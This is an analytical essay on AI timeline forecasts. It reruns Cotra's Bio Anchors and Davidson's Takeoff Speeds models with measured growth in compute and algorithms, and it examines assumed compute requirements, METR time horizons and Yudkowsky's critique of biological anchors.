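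METR also gave two reasons to doubt its own figure, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful before publication, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. The 2024 acceleration is better established because it rests on public benchmark results.

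### Forecasts that moved later

Forecasts don't always get earlier with each revision, even when progress is fast. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then its own development during 2027. The model behind it gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder. By December the group's new model gave 2032, even though time horizons had grown quickly all year. Most of the delay came from modeling more carefully how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding, and less from new evidence.

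After such a year for AI coding, Kokotajlo could not believe that the automated coder was more than five years away, and he noticed that this conflicted with the model. He suspected that his intuition was wrong and mostly followed the model, but he still gave the intuition some weight. After the first months of 2026, he moved his date earlier again. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that actual progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

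The Metaculus median for "weakly general AI" also moved later between 2025 and July 2026, while METR's time horizon rose from a few hours to at least 16. The question's detailed requirements plausibly explain this. The system must do well in the entrance exam after training on fewer than ten such papers, and must learn Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play. Developers who train on most of the internet have little reason to meet either requirement. AI could pass far harder tests of mathematics and programming and the question would still stay open, because nobody had tried to build a system that meets its requirements.

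## Rerunning the model with measured inputs

A model may have given a late date because the forecaster assumed too little growth in its inputs. A hindcast tests this by keeping the old model's structure and compute requirement, replacing the assumed growth rates with the rates researchers later measured, and recalculating the date. If the new date falls in the late 2020s, where observers of rapid progress expected it, the low growth assumptions are enough to explain the gap. If the date moves only part of the way there, something else in the model must also be wrong.

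In his retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander finds that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. He built on John Crox's 2025 rerun of the Takeoff Speeds model. Crox found a wider gap, with about 2.5-fold growth assumed and about 12-fold measured. Both men relied on Epoch AI for the measurements.

| Yearly growth factor | Alexander, assumed | Alexander, measured | Crox, assumed | Crox, measured |
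|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 4–5 |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 12 |

The two values for assumed physical compute are the assumed total divided by 1.3, because both men put the assumed algorithmic progress at about 30% a year.

Alexander uses the figure 3.6 for two different quantities. The forecasters expected effective compute, which combines spending, hardware and algorithms, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. Measured physical compute, which reflects only spending and hardware, grew that fast by itself, and better algorithms contributed another factor of three each year.

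Alexander and Crox agree about algorithms, so their totals differ only because of physical compute. Crox took the assumed growth from the default settings of the Takeoff Speeds website. Each year, spending on chips rises by 19% relative to the world economy, the share of chips used for training rises by about 55%, and the economy grows by 3%, which together multiply spending on training by 1.9. Falling computation prices add very little to compute growth in the model's early years, but Alexander counts them as a separate input, which probably accounts for most of the difference.

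For the measured growth, Alexander multiplied separate trends in spending, price and the length of training runs, which partly reflect companies' plans for the next few years. Crox used Epoch AI's count of the FLOP in large training runs. He noticed that the separate trends give slower growth than this count. Spending growth of 2.6-fold and a 35% yearly gain in FLOP per dollar combine to give 3.5-fold growth, while the count gives 4.6-fold.

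The disagreement over the measured rate hardly affects the result, since covering 12 orders of magnitude takes 11.7 years at 10.7-fold annual growth and 11.1 years at 12-fold. The disagreement over the assumed rate matters more, because 2.5-fold growth takes over eight years longer than 3.6-fold. Crox's figures therefore make the original inputs look much worse than Alexander's figures do.

### The simple formula at the measured rates

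The simple formula shows how much each correction changes the forecast date. The distance is again 12 orders of magnitude from GPT-3 in 2020, and the growth rates are Alexander's.

| Inputs | Yearly growth | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as assumed | 3.6 | 21.6 | About 2042 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7 | 17.9 | About 2038 |
| Algorithms corrected | 8.3 | 13.1 | About 2033 |
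| Both corrected | 10.7 | 11.7 | About 2032 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by eight and a half years, compared with ten years for both corrections. This agrees with Alexander's judgement that fixing that one number would have brought the forecast very close.

The calculation assumes that the measured growth continues until the milestone. Growth of 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to 2025 covers about 5 of the 12 orders of magnitude. The other 7 are projected, and how far to trust that projection depends on where the growth came from.

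### Spending, hardware prices and training time

Cotra's spending forecast has not been too low so far. She forecast $1 billion for 2025. If GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, a figure that participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament used, spending had to grow 2.9-fold a year to reach that amount. The measured rate was 2.6-fold. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train.

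Her assumption looks slow only for the years after 2025, when she expected spending to double every two years, or grow by 41% a year. If spending instead keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the model's dates will be too late for that reason as well, but we can't tell from data up to 2025 whether it will.

Other forecasters expected much less spending than Cotra. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with forecasts from a 2022 tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI estimated that the most expensive run had already reached $60 million in 2023. The superforecasters expected spending to double every 8.4 years after 2024, because many of them multiplied current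 costs by a modest factor, while Cotra worked backwards from what a company would pay for a transformative system.

On hardware, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, which means 32% more FLOP per dollar each year. The Epoch AI figures that Crox used range from 35% to 60% a year. If the lower figure is correct, her rate was nearly right. If the higher one is correct, the price halves about every 18 months.

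The starting level was further off. In 2022 Cotra raised her estimate of how many FLOP a dollar bought in 2020 nearly tenfold. Hadshar gives three reasons. Cotra had based her estimate on an older chip, whose successor was two to three times as powerful. She had used rental prices, while large companies paid a half to a third as much. And she had assumed that training runs achieve a third of a chip's theoretical speed, when developers had since reached about half. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by a factor of about 9.4 (2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5).

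Like an error in the requirement, this shifts the date only once, by less than two years, and Cotra left the rate of price decline unchanged. She had called the hardware forecast the least robust in her report, especially after 2040, but so far it has caused fewer problems than the algorithmic forecast.

Alexander's third component is the length of training runs, which neither Cotra nor Davidson modelled. Running the same chips for twice as long gives twice the FLOP. Length is a separate input if spending means the cost of chips and data centres, as it does for Alexander. If spending means the rental cost of a run, which is closer to how Cotra priced computation in 2020, a longer run costs more and her spending forecast already covers it. Either way, this source of growth runs out quickly. The tournament's forecasters mostly agreed that it is unwise to attempt a run of more than a few months.

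Physical compute as a whole may also grow more slowly. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, a factor of 2.2, while training runs at the leading companies were growing about fivefold a year. A company can sustain that difference only by giving each new run a larger share of its chips, and Epoch AI thought this could go on for another year or two.

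Larger purchases also take longer. A company can rent $30 million of computing power almost at once. It needs about half a year to buy up to $1 billion of chips and one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre. A purchase of around $300 billion requires new chip factories, which take four or five years to build. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI adds a year of delay for every tenfold increase in spending, which moves a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. It acknowledges exceptions, such as Elon Musk's company xAI, which built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

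If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year until 2026 and 6.6-fold a year afterwards (2.2-fold from hardware times 3-fold from algorithms), it covers the 12 orders of magnitude in 2033, a little over a year later than without the slowdown. The delay would be longer if algorithmic progress also slowed, which Epoch AI considers likely because researchers would have less compute for experiments.

### Where the algorithmic estimate came from

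Cotra started from the 16-month halving time reported in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The paper measured it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and counted a network as equal to AlexNet once its five best guesses included the correct label 79.1% of the time.

GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, the two versions of ShuffleNet needed 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet, in 2019, needed 44 times less. Some of the gain came from making fewer passes through the data and some from using less compute per pass, in proportions that varied by network.

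The result depends somewhat on training choices. Hernandez and Brown changed the schedule that controls how fast a network learns, which often made the later networks look two to four times more efficient. They also noted that AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. But over seven years, that difference changes the halving time by only a month or two.

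The choice of task makes a much larger difference. For translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. It halved about every four months for the board game Go and every 25 days for the video game Dota, although these figures cover short periods and mostly the work of single research groups. The ImageNet results were the slowest in their table, with halving times of 16 months for the AlexNet target and 17 for a harder one.

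They also believed that their method underestimates progress, because it can only start measuring once some system has reached the target and so misses the advances that made the target reachable. Scaling up an earlier game-playing system to play Go as well as AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players, might have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. This is a serious omission for a forecast of transformative AI, which nobody has built yet.

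Cotra adjusted the 16 months in the opposite direction, partly because the benchmark was narrow. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, she also argued that a transformative model might need advances in vision, language and movement, so halving the compute needed to train it would mean solving several partly separate problems.

She knew of only one other systematic study, Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields such as chess and physics simulation. She relied on a reading of it that implied halving times of 13 to 36 months. She settled on halving times of two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and expected many readers to disagree.

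Alexander attributes the error to AlexNet's accuracy having become an easy target. Researchers had already found most of the simple improvements there, but they still had much to find in the hardest tasks that AI could do. He cites later research in which the measured speed of improvement varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Hernandez and Brown's data support this only in part. Translation improved much faster than image recognition, but within image recognition the harder target improved no faster than the easier one, which surprised them.

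By 2022 there were signs that Cotra had assumed too slow a rate of algorithmic progress. In a comment on her update that year, a reader asked whether she still used a doubling time of 2.5 years, since newer data suggested that efficiency doubled every year. Marius Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. In her update, Cotra described her original trend lines for spending, hardware and algorithms as simple extrapolations that she had not thought about much.

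Over ten years, the compute requirement falls by a factor of 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude) if it halves every 30 months, and by a factor of about 180 if it halves every 16 months. With a threefold gain each year, it falls by a factor of about 59,000 (4.8 orders of magnitude).

Bio Anchors also caps the total gain from algorithms at between one and five orders of magnitude, so changing its growth rate isn't enough. At a threefold gain each year, algorithms reach the lowest cap in about two years and the highest in ten and a half. With Cotra's spending and price assumptions unchanged, the earlier year-by-year calculation has effective compute crossing 10^35 FLOP in about 2046. If algorithms improve threefold a year without a cap, the date is 2033. With a cap of five orders of magnitude it is 2037, and with a cap of three it stays close to 2046. Using the measured rate therefore also requires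 an assumption about how long it can continue.

### Estimates since 2020

Researchers can count dollars and chips, but they have to infer algorithmic progress from how well systems perform for a given amount of compute. Rerunning the model with newer estimates of algorithmic progress therefore uses as an input some of the observed pace that the model was supposed to predict.

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) studied image recognition again with a different statistical method and found that algorithms double effective compute every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 25 months. That is a yearly gain of between 1.4 and 10 times. The interval includes Hernandez and Brown's 16 months but just excludes Cotra's usual 30. Part of the difference from Hernandez and Brown may come from improved software libraries for running networks on chips, which their count of FLOP left out.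 This result predates ChatGPT's influence on the field and concerns the same kind of task that Cotra used, so the choice of image recognition explains only part of her error.

The usual estimate of algorithmic progress in language models, about threefold a year, comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. The paper covers 2012 to 2023 and counts only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates close to this value, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months, and argues that the agreement is accidental. Two concern the cost of training a model, and the post describes both as misleading, for different reasons. The third concerns the cost of running a model, which has fallen mostly because developers train small models on the output of larger ones. Because the estimates don't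 all measure the same thing, their agreement is only weak support for any of them.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives another reason for caution. It concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost an order of magnitude. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data, which would make "algorithmic progress" the wrong name for it. Forecasters would then need to ask how much longer developers can keep improving their data.

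The highest estimate is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several scores on a broad index of benchmarks, it fits a line through the models that reached that score with less training compute than any before them, to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The required compute fell 16-fold per year on the median line and about 60-fold per year on a weighted average of the lines. The paper's overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

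This is far above threefold partly because it includes everything developers do after pre-training. Whether training a model to reason before answering should count as algorithmic progress is a separate question. The figure may also be too high, because developers of later models have had more opportunity to train towards popular benchmarks and test questions gradually leak into training data.

MIRI's figure also measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. Bio Anchors requires the rate for a level that no model has reached. A company imitating a rival's model can use the rival's published methods and even the model's output, but a company at the frontier has nobody to copy. If algorithms at the frontier had improved 20-fold a year since 2023, with physical compute growing 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would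 cover the 12 orders of magnitude in late 2027. No measurement so far justifies applying the catch-up rate to the frontier, but the result shows how much the forecast date depends on which rate is used.

Treating effective compute as physical compute multiplied by an algorithmic factor may be too simple, because it assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs and large ones. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* tested this assumption by experiment. Most of the innovations tested did save a constant proportion, but together these improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten. Most of the gains over the past decade came from innovations that save a larger proportion as training runs grow.

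Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical example of an algorithm that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25. If the saving rises evenly between those points, each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles it. A developer whose training runs grow 3.6-fold a year would then see efficiency rise by about 40% a year without any new algorithms, which is more than Cotra expected from all algorithmic progress.

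If real algorithms behave like this, some of the error Alexander attributes to algorithms is due to physical compute. If training runs had grown more slowly, measured algorithmic progress would have been slower too. Compute growth and algorithmic progress would also slow down together in future, so the coming limits on chips and data centres would matter more than the calculation with a constant threefold gain suggests.

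### Reruns of the full models

A proper hindcast puts the new inputs into the full model instead of the simple formula.

Hadshar reran Bio Anchors with the tournament forecasts in place of Cotra's inputs. The superforecasters' median forecasts moved the date from 2050 to about 2090, even though the superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, with the compute needed on ImageNet halving every 1.6 years. Their forecast of slower growth in spending had the largest effect, followed by their forecast of a slower fall in hardware prices. Hadshar also lengthened their algorithmic halving time because ImageNet is a narrow benchmark, but this barely changed the results. The caps in Cotra's model may be one reason.

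The same exercise with the Direct Approach, Epoch AI's later model, gave similar results. Hadshar reports a median of 2036 with Epoch AI's inputs, 2065 with the superforecasters' and 2052 with the tournament experts'. Epoch AI put annual spending growth at 34% to 91%, while the superforecasters put it at 6% to 11%. This was again the most important difference, followed by algorithmic progress. A compute-based model can therefore give dates almost thirty years apart with the same method and compute requirement.

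Crox's rerun of the Takeoff Speeds model goes in the other direction, and it is the only one of these that uses measurements up to the mid-2020s. To avoid exaggerating the change, he left the growth of total chip spending alone, because the AI boom had not yet led to a large expansion of chip production. He raised the growth in the share of chips used for training, and he raised the growth of hardware research to match the measured gains in FLOP per dollar.

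The model assumes that each doubling of research effort produces 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. Crox kept this number and set research effort to grow 2.4-fold a year so that efficiency would grow about threefold (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3). Sustaining that gain in the rerun requires companies to more than double the researchers and compute they devote to research every year.

Separately, he lowered the compute requirement by almost four orders of magnitude, based on what he thought AI could already automate. He reported how each change affected the date of full economic automation.

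| Change to the model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Measured growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The measured inputs bring the date forward by five or six years, whereas the simple formula gives a shift of 19 years with Crox's growth rates. The shift is smaller because growth in the original model did not stay at 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, covering 12 orders of magnitude would have taken until the early 2050s. The model got there in 2040 only because investment surged and AI took over research. These feedback loops had already made up for much of the slow start, so faster inputs moved the date less.

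Limits on growth also make the model's date later. The model caps training at 10% of the world's chips. In the original settings, physical compute reaches this limit around 2029 and then grows by only about 25% a year. If training takes a larger share of chips each year, it reaches the limit sooner.

Alexander and Crox draw different conclusions from this rerun. Alexander writes that Crox recalculated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's numbers and got 2030, and he treats the growth rates as almost the whole explanation. But 2030 is Crox's average over a central scenario (2027 to 2028), an aggressive one (2026) and a conservative one (2035). All three also use a lower requirement than the original. With measured growth alone, the model still gives late 2034. Crox attributes about half of the change to the measured inputs.

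The measured inputs account for about half of the change only if they are applied first. Starting from 2040, they bring the date forward by five or six of the eleven or twelve years. If the requirement is lowered first, the date moves to 2032, and the measured inputs then bring it forward by only three or four years, roughly 30% of the total, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed.

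Alexander's view fits Bio Anchors better than it fits the Takeoff Speeds model. Bio Anchors has no feedback from AI to compensate for slow inputs, so correcting them moves the simple formula's date about ten years earlier, to about 2032, if one also removes Cotra's caps. Moving the date from there, or from Crox's late 2034, to the late 2020s requires changing something other than the measured growth rates, as Crox did by lowering the requirement.

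## Checking the assumed compute requirement

The measured growth rates move the models' dates up only to the first half of the 2030s. The dates would move up further, to the late 2020s, if the milestone takes less compute than Cotra and Davidson assumed.

Lowering the compute requirement changes the date less when compute grows faster. A requirement ten times lower brings the date forward by 1.8 years at the assumed growth of 3.6-fold a year, but by just under one year at the measured 10.7-fold. The table applies both rates to the median of each anchor, starting from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

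| Anchor | Requirement (FLOP) | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^32 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10^33 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Overall median | 10^35 | 2042 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 10^37 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

At the assumed growth rate, the model gives 2028 only if the requirement is about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is below even the lifetime anchor, which Cotra weighted at 5%. At the measured rate, the requirement would be about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below the overall median but within a factor of ten of the short-horizon anchor. An overestimated requirement is therefore a poor explanation for the late dates by itself, but a plausible one in combination with underestimated growth.

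Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that the choice of anchor hardly matters. He says the high and low anchors cancel out, so keeping only the medium-horizon anchor gives almost the same median. He also thinks the differences between horizons are small compared with twelve orders of magnitude. That is fair at the measured growth rate, which puts the short and long horizons five years apart. But growth in Bio Anchors slows as spending approaches its ceiling, so each order of magnitude takes longer. In the year-by-year calculation with Cotra's inputs, effective compute passes 10^32 FLOP in 2037 and 10^37 in 2054. In the model as she published it, the choice of horizon could therefore move the date by 17 years.

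Alexander tested the model's sensitivity in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review of the report. He changed the weights of the anchors, cut the spending ceiling from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in hardware prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median date moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift doesn't show that each input matters little, because faster algorithmic progress makes the date earlier while most of his other changes make it later.

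### Cotra's reasons for a lower requirement

In 2022 Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. By her calculation, this change implies that what she had learned since 2020 was three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. She attributed most of the change to further thought and discussions with other people, and little of what she had learned was new measurement.

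Her first reason was the lower bar described earlier, which required automating only most of machine learning research. Automating one field should be easier than automating every field, so a smaller model might be enough. She also thought AI research was unusually easy to learn from short training examples. There is a lot of code to train on, and companies can produce more by recording their engineers' keystrokes or generating exercises. Most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the code, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that led to it.

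In 2020 she had expected that a transformative model would need to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Developers might have to train this ability directly, an approach called meta-learning. They would give the model many whole skills to learn, such as a hard video game or a new type of mathematics, and each skill would count as one training example. If a person takes hours to learn each skill, the effective horizon is also hours, so her median for the effective horizon was several subjective hours.

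By 2022 Cotra had seen little evidence that training models to learn efficiently was taking less compute. Some people cited EfficientZero, a system that learns Atari games from very little play, but Cotra pointed out that it needed a couple of hours per game to learn facts like "the paddle moves left to right", which a person grasps in less than a minute. She now thought the first transformative models might not need to learn efficiently, because coding models trained on short examples might speed up AI research first, and that research could then produce systems that do.

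She therefore added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Her old short-horizon anchor ranged from one to about 1,000 subjective seconds per training example, with a geometric mean of 32, while a language model uses about one. The compute required is proportional to this horizon, so the new anchor requires about 1.5 orders of magnitude less compute than the middle of the old one. She still expected developers to add reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, but with far less data than the original training run.

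One reader doubted that automating researchers would speed up the field so much. The reader argued that computing power was already a major bottleneck, and that recent records on tests of mathematics and general knowledge had come from fairly simple methods combined with massive compute. If so, a model that automates AI research might not lead to transformative AI soon afterwards, and the lower bar is too low.

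Cotra's update also included the nearly tenfold correction to how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. This corrected an error in the starting value and is not evidence that transformative AI needs less compute. The two are easy to confuse because only the ratio R / C matters in the formula, so raising C tenfold changes the date exactly as much as lowering R tenfold. The correction applies only to calculations that start from dollars. The table above starts from the FLOP that GPT-3 used, so its dates need no further correction for price.

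Together, these changes could account for the whole ten years. Moving the crossing from 2046 to 2036 in the year-by-year calculation would mean lowering the requirement by three and a half orders of magnitude, to about 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Switching from the medium-horizon anchor to the short one accounts for two and a half orders of magnitude, and the price correction accounts for nearly all of the remaining one. Cotra's own revision also allowed for faster growth in investment and research, but the date still depended heavily on her judgement about horizons.

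One result from 2022 raised the estimated compute requirement. Cotra had assumed that the data needed to train a model with N parameters grows as N^0.8, but the Chinchilla study found that it should grow in proportion to N. Scaling from GPT-3's roughly 10^11 parameters to the 3 × 10^14 of a brain-sized model would then take 3,000 times as much data, instead of about 600 times. At the assumed growth rate, this adds a little over a year to the forecast.

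Some readers found it backwards that Chinchilla pushed the date later, since it showed how to get more from a given amount of compute and anyone could still use the old recipe. It had this effect because Bio Anchors first sets the model's size by comparison with a brain and then works out how much data a model of that size should have, and Chinchilla called for more data. A forecaster who fixed the level of performance instead, as Epoch AI's Direct Approach does, would have lowered the compute requirement in response to the same result.

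### Effective horizon length and METR's time horizon

Commentators on Bio Anchors often confuse Cotra's horizons with METR's, although hers describe the training examples and METR's describes what the finished system can do. A language model with an effective horizon of about one second might still write a program that would take an engineer five hours, which would give it a METR time horizon of hours.

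Alexander's retrospective on Astral Codex Ten treats the horizon lengths in Cotra's anchors as the length of tasks AI systems can do. He concludes that the "seconds" anchor is ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and now handle tasks that take several hours. He then compares the anchors with the AI Futures team's guess that serious self-improvement needs a time horizon of weeks to months, and suggests that all three neural network anchors may have been off by at least an order of magnitude.

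Under the short-horizon anchor, about 10^32 FLOP of training on short examples would be enough for a transformative model. At the measured growth rate, effective compute in 2026 is around 10^29 FLOP, a thousandth of that amount, so nobody has yet trained a model with enough compute to rule the anchor out.

METR's results may support a short effective horizon. If a system trained mainly to predict the next word can complete tasks that take people hours, then learning to do long tasks doesn't require equally long training examples, which is what Cotra came to believe in 2022. This support is weaker if much of the newer systems' ability comes from reinforcement learning on long tasks, where feedback may arrive only after the whole attempt and the effective horizon is therefore longer.

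### Crox's lower requirement

Crox started from what AI systems could already do, without any comparison to brains. The interactive version of the Takeoff Speeds model has a default requirement of 10^36 FLOP, which he replaced with 2 × 10^32 FLOP. He based the new figure on three estimates.

He first estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had an effective compute of about 10^27 FLOP. For Meta's Llama 3.1, whose size is public, he multiplied the number of parameters by the number of words or word fragments in the training data and by six, a standard approximation, and then adjusted for algorithmic progress since 2022. For OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, he guessed the size from the price of using them. Next, he judged that such systems could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, weighted by economic value. Finally, he used Davidson's estimate that going from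 1% automation to 20% takes two orders of magnitude more compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. Starting from 2.5%, full automation would therefore require a little over five orders of magnitude more effective compute than the systems of late 2024 had.

The 2.5% is the weakest of these numbers, and Crox said it was hard to ground empirically. He thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable. In tests that METR published in November 2024, the best models scored about as well on research engineering problems as human experts who worked for four hours, though people gained much more from extra time. But a score on selected problems doesn't measure what share of a researcher's job a model can take over. As a rough check, Crox reasoned that researchers who earn $500,000 a year should be willing to pay about $500 a month for AI that could do 1% of their work, and he suspected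 they would pay more.

Observers thought AI was advancing quickly partly because the systems of 2024 impressed them. Crox turned a similar impression into a percentage, then used it to lower the compute requirement, which gave an earlier date. If that date agrees with the observers, that is partly because both rest on similar impressions, so citing the agreement as confirmation counts the same evidence twice.

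Varying the impression while holding everything else constant shows how much it matters. The dates below start from 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2024 and assume Crox's twelvefold yearly growth, with no slowdown and no help from AI, so they differ from those of his full rerun.

| Share of AI research automatable in 2024 | Orders of magnitude from 1% to 100% | Requirement (FLOP) | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
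| 10% | 6 | 3 × 10^31 | Early 2029 |
| 2.5% | 6 | 2 × 10^32 | Late 2029 |
| 1% | 6 | 10^33 | Mid-2030 |
| 1% | 8 | 10^35 | Mid-2032 |

At this growth rate, changing the share from 1% to 10% moves the date by less than a year and a half. The model does use an impression of current ability, but its exact value has little effect on the date. Crox's scenarios span a much wider range, from the end of 2026 to about 2035, because he also varied the growth rates and the gap.

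The assumed compute gap between automating 1% and 100% of AI research has a larger effect on the requirement. If 2024 systems could automate 1% and the gap is eight orders of magnitude instead of six, the requirement is 10^35 FLOP, the same as the Bio Anchors median. Someone could therefore accept most of Crox's view of 2024 AI and still keep Cotra's requirement.

Part of his argument also doesn't depend on choosing a percentage. The Takeoff Speeds model calculates the compute needed for each level of automation from two inputs, the compute needed for full automation and the gap between the requirements for 20% and 100%. With the defaults of 10^36 FLOP and four orders of magnitude, 20% automation takes 10^32 FLOP, 5% takes about 4 × 10^30, and automation begins only at 10^30. Under these settings, systems trained with 10^27 FLOP should not have been able to automate any of the work. If they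 could profitably do even 1% of it, the defaults were wrong about the present.

But that observation alone doesn't establish which setting was wrong. Crox kept the gap and lowered the requirement, but a forecaster could just as well keep the requirement at 10^36 FLOP and widen the gap. For 2.5% automation to occur at 10^27 FLOP, the gap between 20% and 100% would have to be about six orders of magnitude, well within Davidson's range of one to nine. At twelvefold growth, effective compute would then reach the requirement in about 2033, three years later than with Crox's choice, although earlier automation might speed up research and reduce that delay.

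Using AI research as the measure also favours an early date. In Davidson's model, research is easier to automate than work that involves robots or physical delays, but Crox needed a requirement for automating the whole economy. Some automation of AI research is weaker evidence about those harder kinds of work. A better test than the 2024 estimate is whether automation rises as his settings imply, to roughly 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025 and 20% or more by the end of 2026.

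### Yudkowsky's objection to biological anchors

Cotra and Crox both lowered the requirement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers on the risks of advanced AI, argued in December 2021 that comparisons with biology cannot provide a value at all. His example was Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010. Moravec compared the growth of computing power with an estimate of the brain's, as Cotra later did. According to *Biological Anchors*, computers reached his projected power two years early, and his estimate for the brain was only 100 times lower than Cotra's, but human-level AI did not appear.

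Cotra's answer is that Moravec left out the compute needed for training. Yudkowsky agreed, but saw a deeper mistake in predicting that AI will arrive when computers match the brain's computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and chips use energy very differently. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how the brain computes than about how it uses energy.

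Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, if its consumption were approaching the brain's just as it began to succeed at vision and speech, and if systems that used as much power as an insect had something like an insect's abilities. He thought these conditions roughly held for computation. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* he also described the framework as a tool for informing timelines, not a complete forecast.

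Yudkowsky also disputed the Bio Anchors assumption that better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed. If that were right, he said, someone using only the methods of 2006 should be able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times as much compute, which he considered absurd. He expected the first human-level AI to come from an approach that nobody yet knew, in which case the estimate of 10^35 FLOP with 2020 algorithms describes a system that nobody will ever build.

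Mark Xu suggested, in a discussion reprinted in *Biological Anchors*, that each algorithm benefits from more compute only within a certain range. Within that range, a newer algorithm reduces the compute needed by only a modest factor. Beyond it, the older algorithm stops improving and can't match the newer one however much compute it uses. Paul Christiano's figures for chess fit this description. With algorithms from about 20 years later, a programmer could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using a fiftieth of the winner's compute, which means the compute needed halved every three and a half years. But the 1995 algorithms could not have reached the 2015 level of play with any realistic amount of compute.

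This supports the assumption that better algorithms reduce the compute requirement at a steady rate, but only for abilities that AI already has. The assumption is still in serious doubt for transformative AI, because 2020 algorithms might stop improving with more compute long before 10^35 FLOP. No amount of compute would then be enough with 2020 algorithms, so a forecaster couldn't find the right requirement by adjusting the forecast's weights.

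Carl Shulman replied that new methods tend to appear once researchers have enough compute to experiment with. If so, the brain can still serve as an upper bound, because researchers should match it by the time they have as much compute as evolution's design needed, and sooner if that design was inefficient. It would then not be surprising if they matched it before the date in Bio Anchors.

Yudkowsky thought the model gave dates that were too late. He put the compute needed for training between that of a human childhood and that of all of evolution, and expected new methods to move it towards the childhood figure. That range runs from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, so it supports earlier dates but no particular one. New methods could also need more compute, as deep learning needed more than Moravec had imagined. By 2026, Alexander could find no paradigm shift of the kind he had understood Yudkowsky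 to predict, and the scaling laws had mostly held. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 looked too late, but so far the reason has been progress within the known paradigm.

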